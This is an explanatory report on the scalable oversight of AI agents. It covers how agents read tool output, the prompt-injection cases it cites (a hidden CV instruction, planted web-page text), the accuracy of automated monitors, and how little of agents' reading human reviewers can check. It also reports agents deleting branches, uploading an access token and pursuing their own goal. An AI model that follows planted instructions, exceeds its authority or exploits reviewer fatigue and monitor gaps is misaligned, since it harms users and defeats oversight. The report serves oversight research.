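# Overseeing AI agents that read more than people can review

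## How an agent takes in information and what an overseer can check

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it has finished a task. The tools are ordinary software for things like opening files, searching the web, running commands and sending emails. People use agents to write code, look things up and deal with correspondence, and an agent doing this work reads far more text than anyone involved will. Overseeing an agent means finding out, in limited time, whether it did what its users wanted and whether the material it relied on was sound.

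This problem was called "scalable oversight" before agents like these existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five research problems, using the example of an office-cleaning robot whose trainers have no time to inspect every result in detail and so rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the term for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Quantity has since become a problem of its own. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report AI writing 75% or more of their new code, and argues that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts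 to follow.

### One session from start to finish

A session is one run of an agent on one task. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to check whether a project's payment library is out of date, and to upgrade it if so. (The example and all its numbers are invented.) The agent program sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the engineer's request. The model processes this text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It can respond with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call.

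Here the model requests the file that lists the project's dependencies. The program opens the file, appends the contents to the original prompt and queries the model again, steps that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent. The model then requests the library's release notes from the web, and the program fetches the page and appends that too. With both the file and the page in the prompt, the model requests an edit and a test run. Its next response contains no tool call, which ends the loop, and the engineer reads, "Upgraded the payment library, all tests pass."

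| Query to the model | Text added since the last query | New tokens | Tokens the model reads | What the model requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool list, request | 5,000 | 5,000 | Open the dependency file |
| 2 | Contents of the file | 2,000 | 7,000 | Fetch the release notes |
| 3 | The web page | 12,000 | 19,000 | Edit the file, run the tests |
| 4 | Edit confirmation, test output | 1,000 | 20,000 | Nothing: final message |

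The model has processed 51,000 tokens by the end, but most of that is repetition, because each prompt contains the whole of the one before. An overseer can skip the repeats. The distinct input, meaning text counted once however often the model re-reads it, is 20,000 tokens, or around 15,000 words, behind a one-line report. (The table leaves out the model's own short requests, which also join the prompt.)

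The web page from the second request is still in the prompt when the model chooses what to edit and which command to run, in the same running text as the engineer's instructions. Anything the agent reads can therefore affect anything it does later in the session.

Real sessions get much longer than this. Bolin mentions agents making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to exhaust the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one query. Near the limit, the program compacts the conversation by replacing older material with a summary. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own fresh prompt, and it gets back only the subagent's final response. So at the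 end of a long session, the text in the model's context window can be a poor record of what happened earlier.

The overseer instead needs the transcript, the full record of the session's instructions, tool calls, tool results and, where available, reasoning. Someone has to arrange to save this record. Anthropic's toolkit, for instance, lets a company run its own code just before compaction, which it can use to archive the full transcript. Reasoning is the least complete part of the record. In the Codex records that Bolin prints, the model's reasoning appears as a short readable summary alongside an encrypted version. For customers who have opted into OpenAI's Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key and the customer keeps the data, so neither can read the full reasoning alone.

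### Who is looking, and at what

The engineer in the example is one overseer, and probably the one who best understands the task. But a user may see very little, because a company building on Anthropic's toolkit can handle only the final result instead of passing along every step. Someone who gets only the final result has one sentence to review.

A security team reviews many sessions, most of them other people's, and depends on logs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises teams to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. He singles out failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries, and the failures may be the first sign of an attack.

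The agent's developer can change the product, and it can collect failures from many sessions to find out what needs changing. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour for this purpose. An outside investigator, such as a regulator or a hired auditor, usually arrives after something has gone wrong and works from whatever records the other parties happened to keep.

### What the final message leaves out

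An overseer who judges only what the agent produced, and ignores its input, can miss problems. In the payment library example, the release notes might have contained a line, planted by a stranger, telling AI tools to install a different package. The page might have been two years old, and the "latest" version on it might have a known flaw. The agent might have misread the dependency file and upgraded a copy that only the tests use. Or the tests might have needed a password, and the agent took one from another project's settings. The agent's closing message could be identical in all of these cases, and it could still be true.

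The planted line is a prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. It arrives through untrusted input, which is content from anyone the user has not authorised to direct the agent. Most web pages and incoming emails are untrusted input. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model in the recruitment software to approve it, when the model was asked to score it. He says this works because a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, and predicts the next token from all the text so far. Programmers largely solved the equivalent problem in databases by enforcing such a boundary, but he doubts that anyone will manage the same for language models.

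Planted instructions are already on the open web, though so far they are mostly crude. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages. The most common template is a request for random numbers. They also tested 13 models in 5,200 trials. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to around 1% or less when the page's structure was intact. Google reported a similar search in April 2026 and found mainly pranks, experiments and attempts at self-promotion, but malicious instances grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both searches began from known phrasings, so they would have missed instructions worded in unfamiliar ways.

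About 70% of the instances Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. A reviewer who opens the same address to check on the agent may well see nothing odd, so the record has to include the text that the agent received.

Bad input doesn't have to contain instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats malicious data and malicious instructions as separate ways to attack an agent. A false statement can mislead an agent in much the same way even when no one is attacking the system. Germain, a BBC technology reporter, describes a harmless case in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published a page on his personal website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, put himself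 first, and cited a recent contest in South Dakota as evidence. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. The answer named a specific event and place and included real journalists. Nothing in its wording would have made a reader suspicious, and the fault was visible only in the source.

Two benchmarks from July 2026 measure how much a single misleading document can change an agent's conclusions. In *DRNOISE* (2026), an agent can work out the right answer from two independent chains of records, neither of which states it directly. Adding one plausible document that directly states a wrong answer cut accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points in four models that had done well without it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), one misleading document raised the average share of research reports endorsing a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Models classified those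 same documents as misleading when they examined them as a separate task, so recognising a misleading document seems to be a different skill from rejecting it during a long task.

Both experiments used documents designed to mislead, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary browsing. Poor pages are still fairly common. *SafeSearch* (2025) flagged 380 of 8,933 websites from search results (4.3%) as probable content farms, which publish shallow articles to attract search traffic.

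Some failures start inside the agent, when it misreads an instruction or does more than it was authorized to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log in which agents deleted remote code branches after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. When a user wrote "cancel my job", an agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic's list of causes also includes a model pursuing its own goal.

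An overseer can sometimes judge such actions without seeing the whole input. Sending passwords to an unknown website, for example, is wrong whatever prompted it. The automated check that Anthropic describes uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but deliberately leaves out the tool results, because hostile text in them might sway the check too. Without those results, the check cannot determine whether the agent got a job's identifier from a real query or made it up. For a research report, where the "action" is a paragraph of claims, an overseer who saw only the output would have almost nothing to judge it by.

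### Before an action, during a session, afterwards

An overseer can step in before an action runs. In a gated action, the program holds the tool call until a rule, an automated check or a person approves it. This is the only point at which a check can prevent harm outright, but it is also the point of greatest time pressure, because the agent is waiting, and the overseer can't yet see the rest of the session. If the overseer refuses, Anthropic's toolkit returns the rejection to the model as a tool result. The model typically tries another approach, so the overseer may soon face a second version of the same request.

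During a session, a person or a program can watch results as they arrive and add a warning or stop the run. Anthropic's product scans file contents and web pages for signs of prompt injection before the model reads them. A person would struggle to do this at an agent's pace. Amodei and colleagues foresaw this difficulty, writing that an agent might act too often or too fast for humans to judge.

After a session ends, a reviewer has time to read the complete transcript, compare it with other sessions and trace a claim back to the page it came from. By then any harm has already happened, and how much that matters depends on the action. An engineer can restore an earlier version of an edited file in seconds but can't take back an email the agent has sent.

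### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check at any stage can make two kinds of error. A miss is a bad item that the check lets through, and the miss rate is the share of all bad items that get through. A false alarm is a harmless item that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all harmless items that it flags. To give a sense of scale, Anthropic tested its automated check on agent actions using 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees. The counts here are approximate because they are calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

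| | Bad action (52 tested) | Harmless action (10,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Check lets it through | Miss: about 9 | Correct pass: about 9,960 |
| Check flags it | Correct catch: about 43 | False alarm: about 40 |

That is a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Reducing one tends to increase the other. The check's first, stricter stage missed only 6.6% of the bad actions but flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage rechecks whatever the first has flagged, and it removed most of the false alarms but also cleared some of the bad actions the first had caught. The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

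In this test, the two columns give rates for separate sets of actions, each with its own denominator, so the bottom row doesn't show that about half of all alarms are real. In everyday use, that share depends on how common bad actions are, and they are presumably much rarer than 52 in every 10,052.

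## Measuring how much agents read against how much people can review

Miss rates and false-alarm rates describe only the items that a check examines. An organisation also needs to know how much agent activity nobody examines. To find out, it has to compare how much its agents read in a day with how much its reviewers can read. It can easily overestimate how much its agents read, because the token count on a model provider's bill is usually many times larger than the amount of text involved.

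### Billed tokens and distinct tokens

A provider charges for every token in every query, including the repeats. Suppose a session has ten turns, where a turn is one query to the model, and each turn adds 5,000 tokens of new text. (These numbers are invented.)

| Turn | Length of the prompt, which is also the distinct input so far | Billed input so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
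| 3 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 275,000 |

If each turn is billed for the whole conversation so far, an agent that adds 5,000 tokens in each of 10 turns has read 50,000 distinct tokens, but the provider has billed 275,000, or 5.5 times as many. In general, a session of *n* turns that each add *k* tokens has a distinct input of *nk* and a billed input of *kn*(*n* + 1)/2, which is (*n* + 1)/2 times as large. At 100 turns, that factor is about 50. Because the factor grows with session length, no single rate converts a month's bill into an amount of text.

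The usage records behind the bill are more helpful. Providers cache prompts, storing the results of processing a text and reusing them at a discount when the next prompt begins the same way. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) lists three resulting kinds of input: uncached tokens, cache-creation tokens (text stored for later) and cache-read tokens (text reused). *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) explains in its cost estimates that, when the cache works as intended, each turn writes to the cache only what is new since the previous turn and reads the rest from it. Adding uncached and cache-creation tokens therefore gives a fair estimate of distinct input.

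Three sets of records from 2026 show how small the new portion can be. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) follows one developer at the electronics company Pegatron over two periods of 28 days. The figures below come from the first period, when the developer used Claude Code. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports the resources used by its own experiments, which an agent built and ran over eight days in two sessions totalling 3,610 turns.

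| Records | Total input tokens | New input tokens | New share | Input tokens per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues | 989 million | 48.5 million | 4.9% | 273 |
| *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* | 1,661 million | 48.7 million | 2.9% | 437 |
| Peng and colleagues | 15,310 million | about 107 million | 0.7% | about 760 |

Treating the billed figure as the amount of reading would overestimate it by a factor of between 20 and 140. For the two marathon sessions, the simple formula predicts a factor of about 900, but the recorded factor is 34, probably because a prompt can't keep growing once it reaches the context window's limit and the program compacts it.

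The estimate from usage records also has errors. Cached text expires, sometimes within minutes, and the next query writes it again, so the same words are counted twice. The agent's earlier output also enters the cache as if it were new input. Subagents cause a larger error, an undercount. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main session's log recorded only the last internal query of each subagent, with no indication that the others were missing. For 106 delegated jobs, the log showed 6.0 million tokens, while the subagents' transcripts showed 59.8 million.

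The label "input tokens" can also mislead. In the same records, that field counted only uncached input tokens, which totalled 167,541 over ten weeks, so a dashboard that plotted it would show about 0.3% of the new text. An organisation that needs a reliable figure should count from the transcripts, including those of subagents, and count each message and tool result once.

### How much agents read

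Agents use far more tokens to work on code than models use to chat or reason about it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. Each model attempted every task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. On average, a task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning problem about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-round chat about code. These totals count the same text again each time a model rereads it, so the agents did not take in 1,200 times as much material. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose usage they broke down by type, cache reads (input repeated from earlier calls) were the largest category at every stage of the work.

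Token use also varied between runs of the same task. When a model attempted a task four times, its largest run used on average about twice as many tokens as its smallest, and the gap could reach a factor of 30. Software experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person were a poor guide to token use, with a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Of the tasks that experts had rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models did little better when Bai and colleagues asked them to forecast their own usage. Their correlations peaked at 0.39, and their forecasts were consistently too low. A manager therefore can't plan review time from the day's task list and has to measure how much the agents read afterwards.

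These proportions apply to agents that work on existing material. *Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) examines 30 runs of ChatDev, in which several agents act as the staff of a software company and write small programs from a short description. Input made up only 53.9% of the tokens, because the agents had little to read except each other's work.

Many agents can also run at the same time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes this gap as a sign that a few people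 are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly. Median use would therefore be a poor guide to where the unreviewed material is.

Token use can be roughly estimated from spending. After cache discounts, the developer in Peng and colleagues' study paid an effective $0.57 per million tokens for Claude. At that rate, $600 buys about a billion billed tokens. Based on the shares of new tokens in the table above, between 7 and 52 million of those would be distinct. This estimate applies one company's costs to another company's usage, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Even the low end is more than 60 times what one person can read in six hours.

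Token totals for whole platforms are enormous, but we can learn less about agents from them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic up to November 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The researchers had access to token counts and other metadata, but not to the text. By early September 2026, OpenRouter was handling 137 trillion tokens a week, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). That is 20 times its level at the start of the year, and more than the whole of the earlier dataset.

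Google's own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in late October, or about 46 trillion a day. O'Shei (2026) relays this figure from Google's chief executive in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, but cautions that much of it comes from Google's Search and Workspace products. Gemini 4 Neon, a new Google model, passed 100 trillion tokens within three weeks of its November launch (EconoTimes, *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens*, 2026). In *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*, Hale (2026) puts the total for China at over 140 trillion a day. These totals mix chat with agents, input with output and new text with repeats. They are evidence of rapid growth, but an organisation can't use them to estimate the gap between what its agents read and what its people can review.

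### How much people can read

Human reading speed has changed much less. Brysbaert's 2019 review, *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and put the average for adults silently reading English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. A person reading at that speed for six hours would read 85,680 words, about the length of a novel.

Checking is slower than reading ordinary prose for its meaning. Kemerer and Paulk, in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), found that reviewing code at 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective. Assuming ten tokens per line, that is at most 2,000 tokens an hour, compared with roughly 19,000 for reading prose.

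One large annotation project shows roughly how long it takes to check a complete transcript. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 transcripts of agents answering research questions and had experts mark the steps where a harmful error occurred. Two AI models first suggested likely errors, and two experts then checked the suggestions against the full transcript. The seven experts spent over 300 hours each, an average of at least 45 minutes of expert time per transcript. They had help that an everyday reviewer would often lack, since their screen showed the correct answer to the research question and software had already divided the log into segments by purpose.

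### Coverage in a worked example

Consider an imaginary organisation with 1,000 agent sessions a day, 300,000 distinct input tokens per session, and five reviewers who each read for six hours a day. All these numbers are assumptions. Coverage is the share of agent activity that an overseer inspects, and measured by volume it is the number of words the reviewers read divided by the number of distinct words the agents take in:

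$$\text{coverage by volume} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{minutes each} \times \text{words per minute}}{\text{sessions} \times \text{distinct tokens per session} \times 0.75}$$

The factor of 0.75 converts tokens to words. The agents read 300 million tokens a day, or 225 million words. Five reviewers, each reading for 360 minutes a day at 238 words per minute, can read about 428,000 words, or 0.19% of what the agents read. One session would take a reviewer almost 16 hours, so the five reviewers can read slightly less than two sessions a day. To read everything, the organisation would need about 2,600 reviewers.

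The coverage estimate depends on the assumed 300,000 tokens per session. The engineer whose records Vartziotis and colleagues analysed averaged about 1.15 million new tokens per session, but those sessions were long conversations covering many separate requests. The average per request was about 64,000. Coverage would be 0.05% if the organisation's sessions were like the engineer's, and 0.9% if they were like the engineer's single requests. If the reviewers read only code, at Kemerer and Paulk's rate and ten tokens a line, coverage at 300,000 tokens per session would fall to 0.02%.

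The same engineer's agent read an average of roughly 730,000 words a day over about 50 working days, more than eight people reading full time could have read. The gap therefore does not depend on having a thousand sessions.

### Counting sessions or actions instead of words

An organisation can measure review in units other than words, such as sessions inspected or consequential actions checked. Consequential actions are those that are costly or hard to undo, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting live data. The table shows how much the imaginary organisation's 30 reviewer-hours a day would cover in each unit. The estimates are based on an assumed three consequential actions per session and two minutes to check each one. The figure of 45 minutes per session comes from the annotation project.

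| What the reviewers do | Time per item | Inspected each day | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every word | 15.8 hours per session | 428,000 of 225 million words | 0.19% by volume |
| Check transcripts with AI suggestions | 45 minutes per session | 40 of 1,000 sessions | 4% by session |
| Check consequential actions | 2 minutes per action | 900 of 3,000 actions | 30% by action |

The same five people working the same hours could truthfully report coverage of 0.19%, 4% or 30%, depending on the unit. A coverage figure means very little without a unit, and even with one it leaves out a lot.

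Session coverage depends heavily on what counts as inspecting a session. If each session ends with a 100-word message (another assumption), the reviewers could read all 1,000 messages in a combined total of about seven hours and claim to have covered 100% of sessions. But they would learn little about how the agents reached their results. Wang and colleagues found harmful errors along the way in 36.9% of the transcripts that ended in success.

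It also matters which sessions reviewers choose, because sessions differ so much in size. The engineer's records covered six projects, and someone who reviewed all of the four smallest would have covered 24 of the 45 transcript files but only 19% of the tokens. Reviewers under pressure to finish a quota have a reason to pick the short sessions.

Counting by action puts reviewers' time closest to where harm occurs, and it is probably the most useful of the three methods for an organisation worried about payments or deleted data. But it needs a list of consequential actions, and any action missing from the list is left out of both the numerator and the denominator, so an incomplete list makes coverage look better. Two minutes per action is also an optimistic estimate. That may be enough time to see that an agent is about to email a customer list to an outside address, but not to trace how the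 address got into the session. If tracing it took ten minutes, coverage would drop from 30% to 6%. For an agent that writes research reports, there may be no action to count, because the harm comes when someone believes a wrong sentence.

Whatever the unit, coverage measures where people looked. It says nothing about how much they noticed, and overloaded reviewers overlook a good deal.

### Does volume overstate the problem?

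A sceptic could say that 0.19% sounds alarming but that reviewers lose very little by skipping the files they don't review. Agents open the same files repeatedly, most of those files are company documents that somebody has already checked, and most of the rest are irrelevant to the task, on this view.

Repetition can still inflate the count after re-sent prompts are removed. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, about half of the file actions by several of the higher-cost models were repeats on a file the agent had already handled. A count based on cache writes can treat each viewing as new text. Across an organisation, hundreds of sessions will also load the same instructions and shared code, which a reviewer needs to read only once. Some repeats are worth reviewing again, because the agent may have edited the file in between.

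Earlier review also reduces the work, but by less than it might seem. People who approved a document last year weren't checking what an agent might do after reading it, and they can't have approved a web page the agent fetched this morning. AI writes most new code at some companies, as Bodkin and colleagues note, so the share of code there that people have checked is probably shrinking.

The people who start the sessions also review some of their agents' work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so someone was following them at least some of the time. But if every user in the imaginary organisation spent five minutes reading their agent's transcript, they would add only 0.53 percentage points to its coverage by volume.

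Most of what an agent reads is surely irrelevant to whether the session went well, but relevance is hard to judge in advance. A reviewer who took the one misleading document in a *DRNOISE* task for background and skipped it would have had no explanation for the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary runs, where the damaging step is often an early assumption that the agent reuses in later steps without checking it.

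The formula can include the sceptic's discounts. Suppose that half of the organisation's 300 million daily tokens are repeats, that people have already reviewed half of what remains, and that 80% of the rest is irrelevant. That leaves 15 million tokens a day, or 11 million words, of relevant, new and unreviewed text. Reading it all would take about 130 people rather than 2,600, but the five reviewers would still cover only 3.8% of it.

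Five people could read everything that mattered only if it came to no more than about 570 tokens of each 300,000-token session. In many sessions it may well be that little, perhaps one web page's instructions and the command that followed. The organisation would still need a way to find those tokens without reading the whole session.

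## What human reviewers catch, and which decisions to leave to them

Checking 900 consequential actions a day does little good if reviewers approve the dangerous ones too. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people do this. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because the same post announces that an automated check will replace most permission prompts in the company's coding agent.

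### One dangerous prompt in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where a coding agent asked them for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one of these requests showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

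Human reviewers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining counts can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

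Adding these testers after the check would hardly have helped. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

The testers also got worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check blocked dangerous commands at a steady rate throughout.

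At these rates, the share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop is much smaller than the share of actions they check. The imaginary organisation's five reviewers check 900 of 3,000 consequential actions a day (all assumed numbers), or 30%. If dangerous actions are spread evenly and the reviewers do as well as the testers, they will stop about 4% of the dangerous actions. Each reviewer handles 180 actions a day, so the late-session rate may also apply, and at that rate they will stop 1.5%. Reviewers who have two minutes for each action and no code of their own to write should do better than that, but the organisation would have to test them to find out.

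### Approval fatigue in everyday use

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less and less attention as they pile up. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. However, people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having noticed any danger.

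Many users let agents take some actions without asking them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do most of what the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

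Programmers give fairly ordinary reasons for this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another, with three hours to deliver, planned to read nothing and test the result. These are self-reports, so people probably review requests less carefully than the figures suggest.

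Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey, found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems).

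Because reviewers tire, asking them more often can also make a system less safe, as Turan argues from modelling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a reviewer catches the dangerous ones at Anthropic's rates of 17% in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. (The action counts are invented and the sudden drop is a simplification.) A reviewer who sees all 200 actions can expect to catch 0.8 dangerous ones. If a filter instead sends only 40 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer can expect to catch 1.4, even though they never see the other two dangerous actions.

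### How far to trust the comparison

With 1,053 testers, a standard 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 12% to 16%, so chance is a minor concern. A bigger concern is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused one in seven prompts at random would also have stopped about 14% of the dangerous ones. Real users refuse only 3% of prompts, so the testers were probably recognising some of the danger, but their catch rate late in a session, 5%, is close to what indiscriminate refusals might produce.

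The setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, but these testers were working in someone else's test environment and had less reason to look than an engineer whose own live database was at risk. The late-session drop may also partly reflect which testers were still answering prompts after the first 50, since people who approve everything get there sooner. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make each swap.

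Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the actions that the task required.

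That catch rate is more than four times the testers'. But Yan's participants had an easier job, with plain-language descriptions, nothing else to do, and a session that took about 11 minutes including the questionnaires. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach. So people can catch most bad actions under good conditions, but about a third still get through.

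Fewer prompts did not help in so short a session. For another group, a model approved 8 harmless actions itself and passed the other 10, including all the overreaching ones, to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work from May and June 2026. The company took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

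These are shares of flagged sessions, and the post doesn't give the flagging rates. If the pipeline had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones (invented figures), there would have been 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with the check, which reverses the order. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps based on how risky the work was. A model did the grading, so both the check and the grader could have missed harm that looks innocent to a model.

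The experiment is better evidence than the production data. It supports the claim that people clicking through prompts miss most of the dangerous commands, but its 13.6% figure shouldn't be treated as a fixed rate for human reviewers.

### Complacency and rare targets

Long before language models, psychologists studied similar failures in people who supervise automatic equipment. They use "complacency" to mean monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found complacency in both experts and novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome the problem. A programmer who answers permission prompts while thinking about the code is in much the same position.

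People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in crowded images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a command isn't a visual search, so the exact rates don't carry over. The effect may still explain part of the difference between Yan's participants, for whom 39% of actions were overreach, and Anthropic's testers, who each met one planted command.

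High stakes do not reliably make reviewers more attentive. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people deceived through compromised agents, 75.9% of users said they check the AI's work. Users noticed 7.3% of the attacks in the medical task, which they rated the riskiest.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a check in plain view, and sometimes passed the checks despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread the evidence in front of them. The failures imagined in the payment library example were all silent.

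### How people review code written by agents

Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on before it is added to the project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found that 61.4% had no review. Of those that were reviewed, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI tools.

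This does not look like neglect when compared with how the same projects treat code written by people. The percentages in the first three rows below are shares of all pull requests, calculated from the study's counts.

| In projects with both kinds | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |
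| Human reviewers only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments that direct an AI tool or other automation | 34.5% | 6.4% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests in each group, so they were not ignoring the agents' work. But about a third of their comments on that work were instructions to an AI tool or to the project's automation, such as a request to fix a failed test, and the rest include remarks as slight as "thanks". A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since the developer who ran the agent may have done so before submitting it.

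Other evidence is mixed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agent-written pull requests than human-written ones, though the median pull request in both groups had no inline comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers took more care or that the code had more mistakes to fix.

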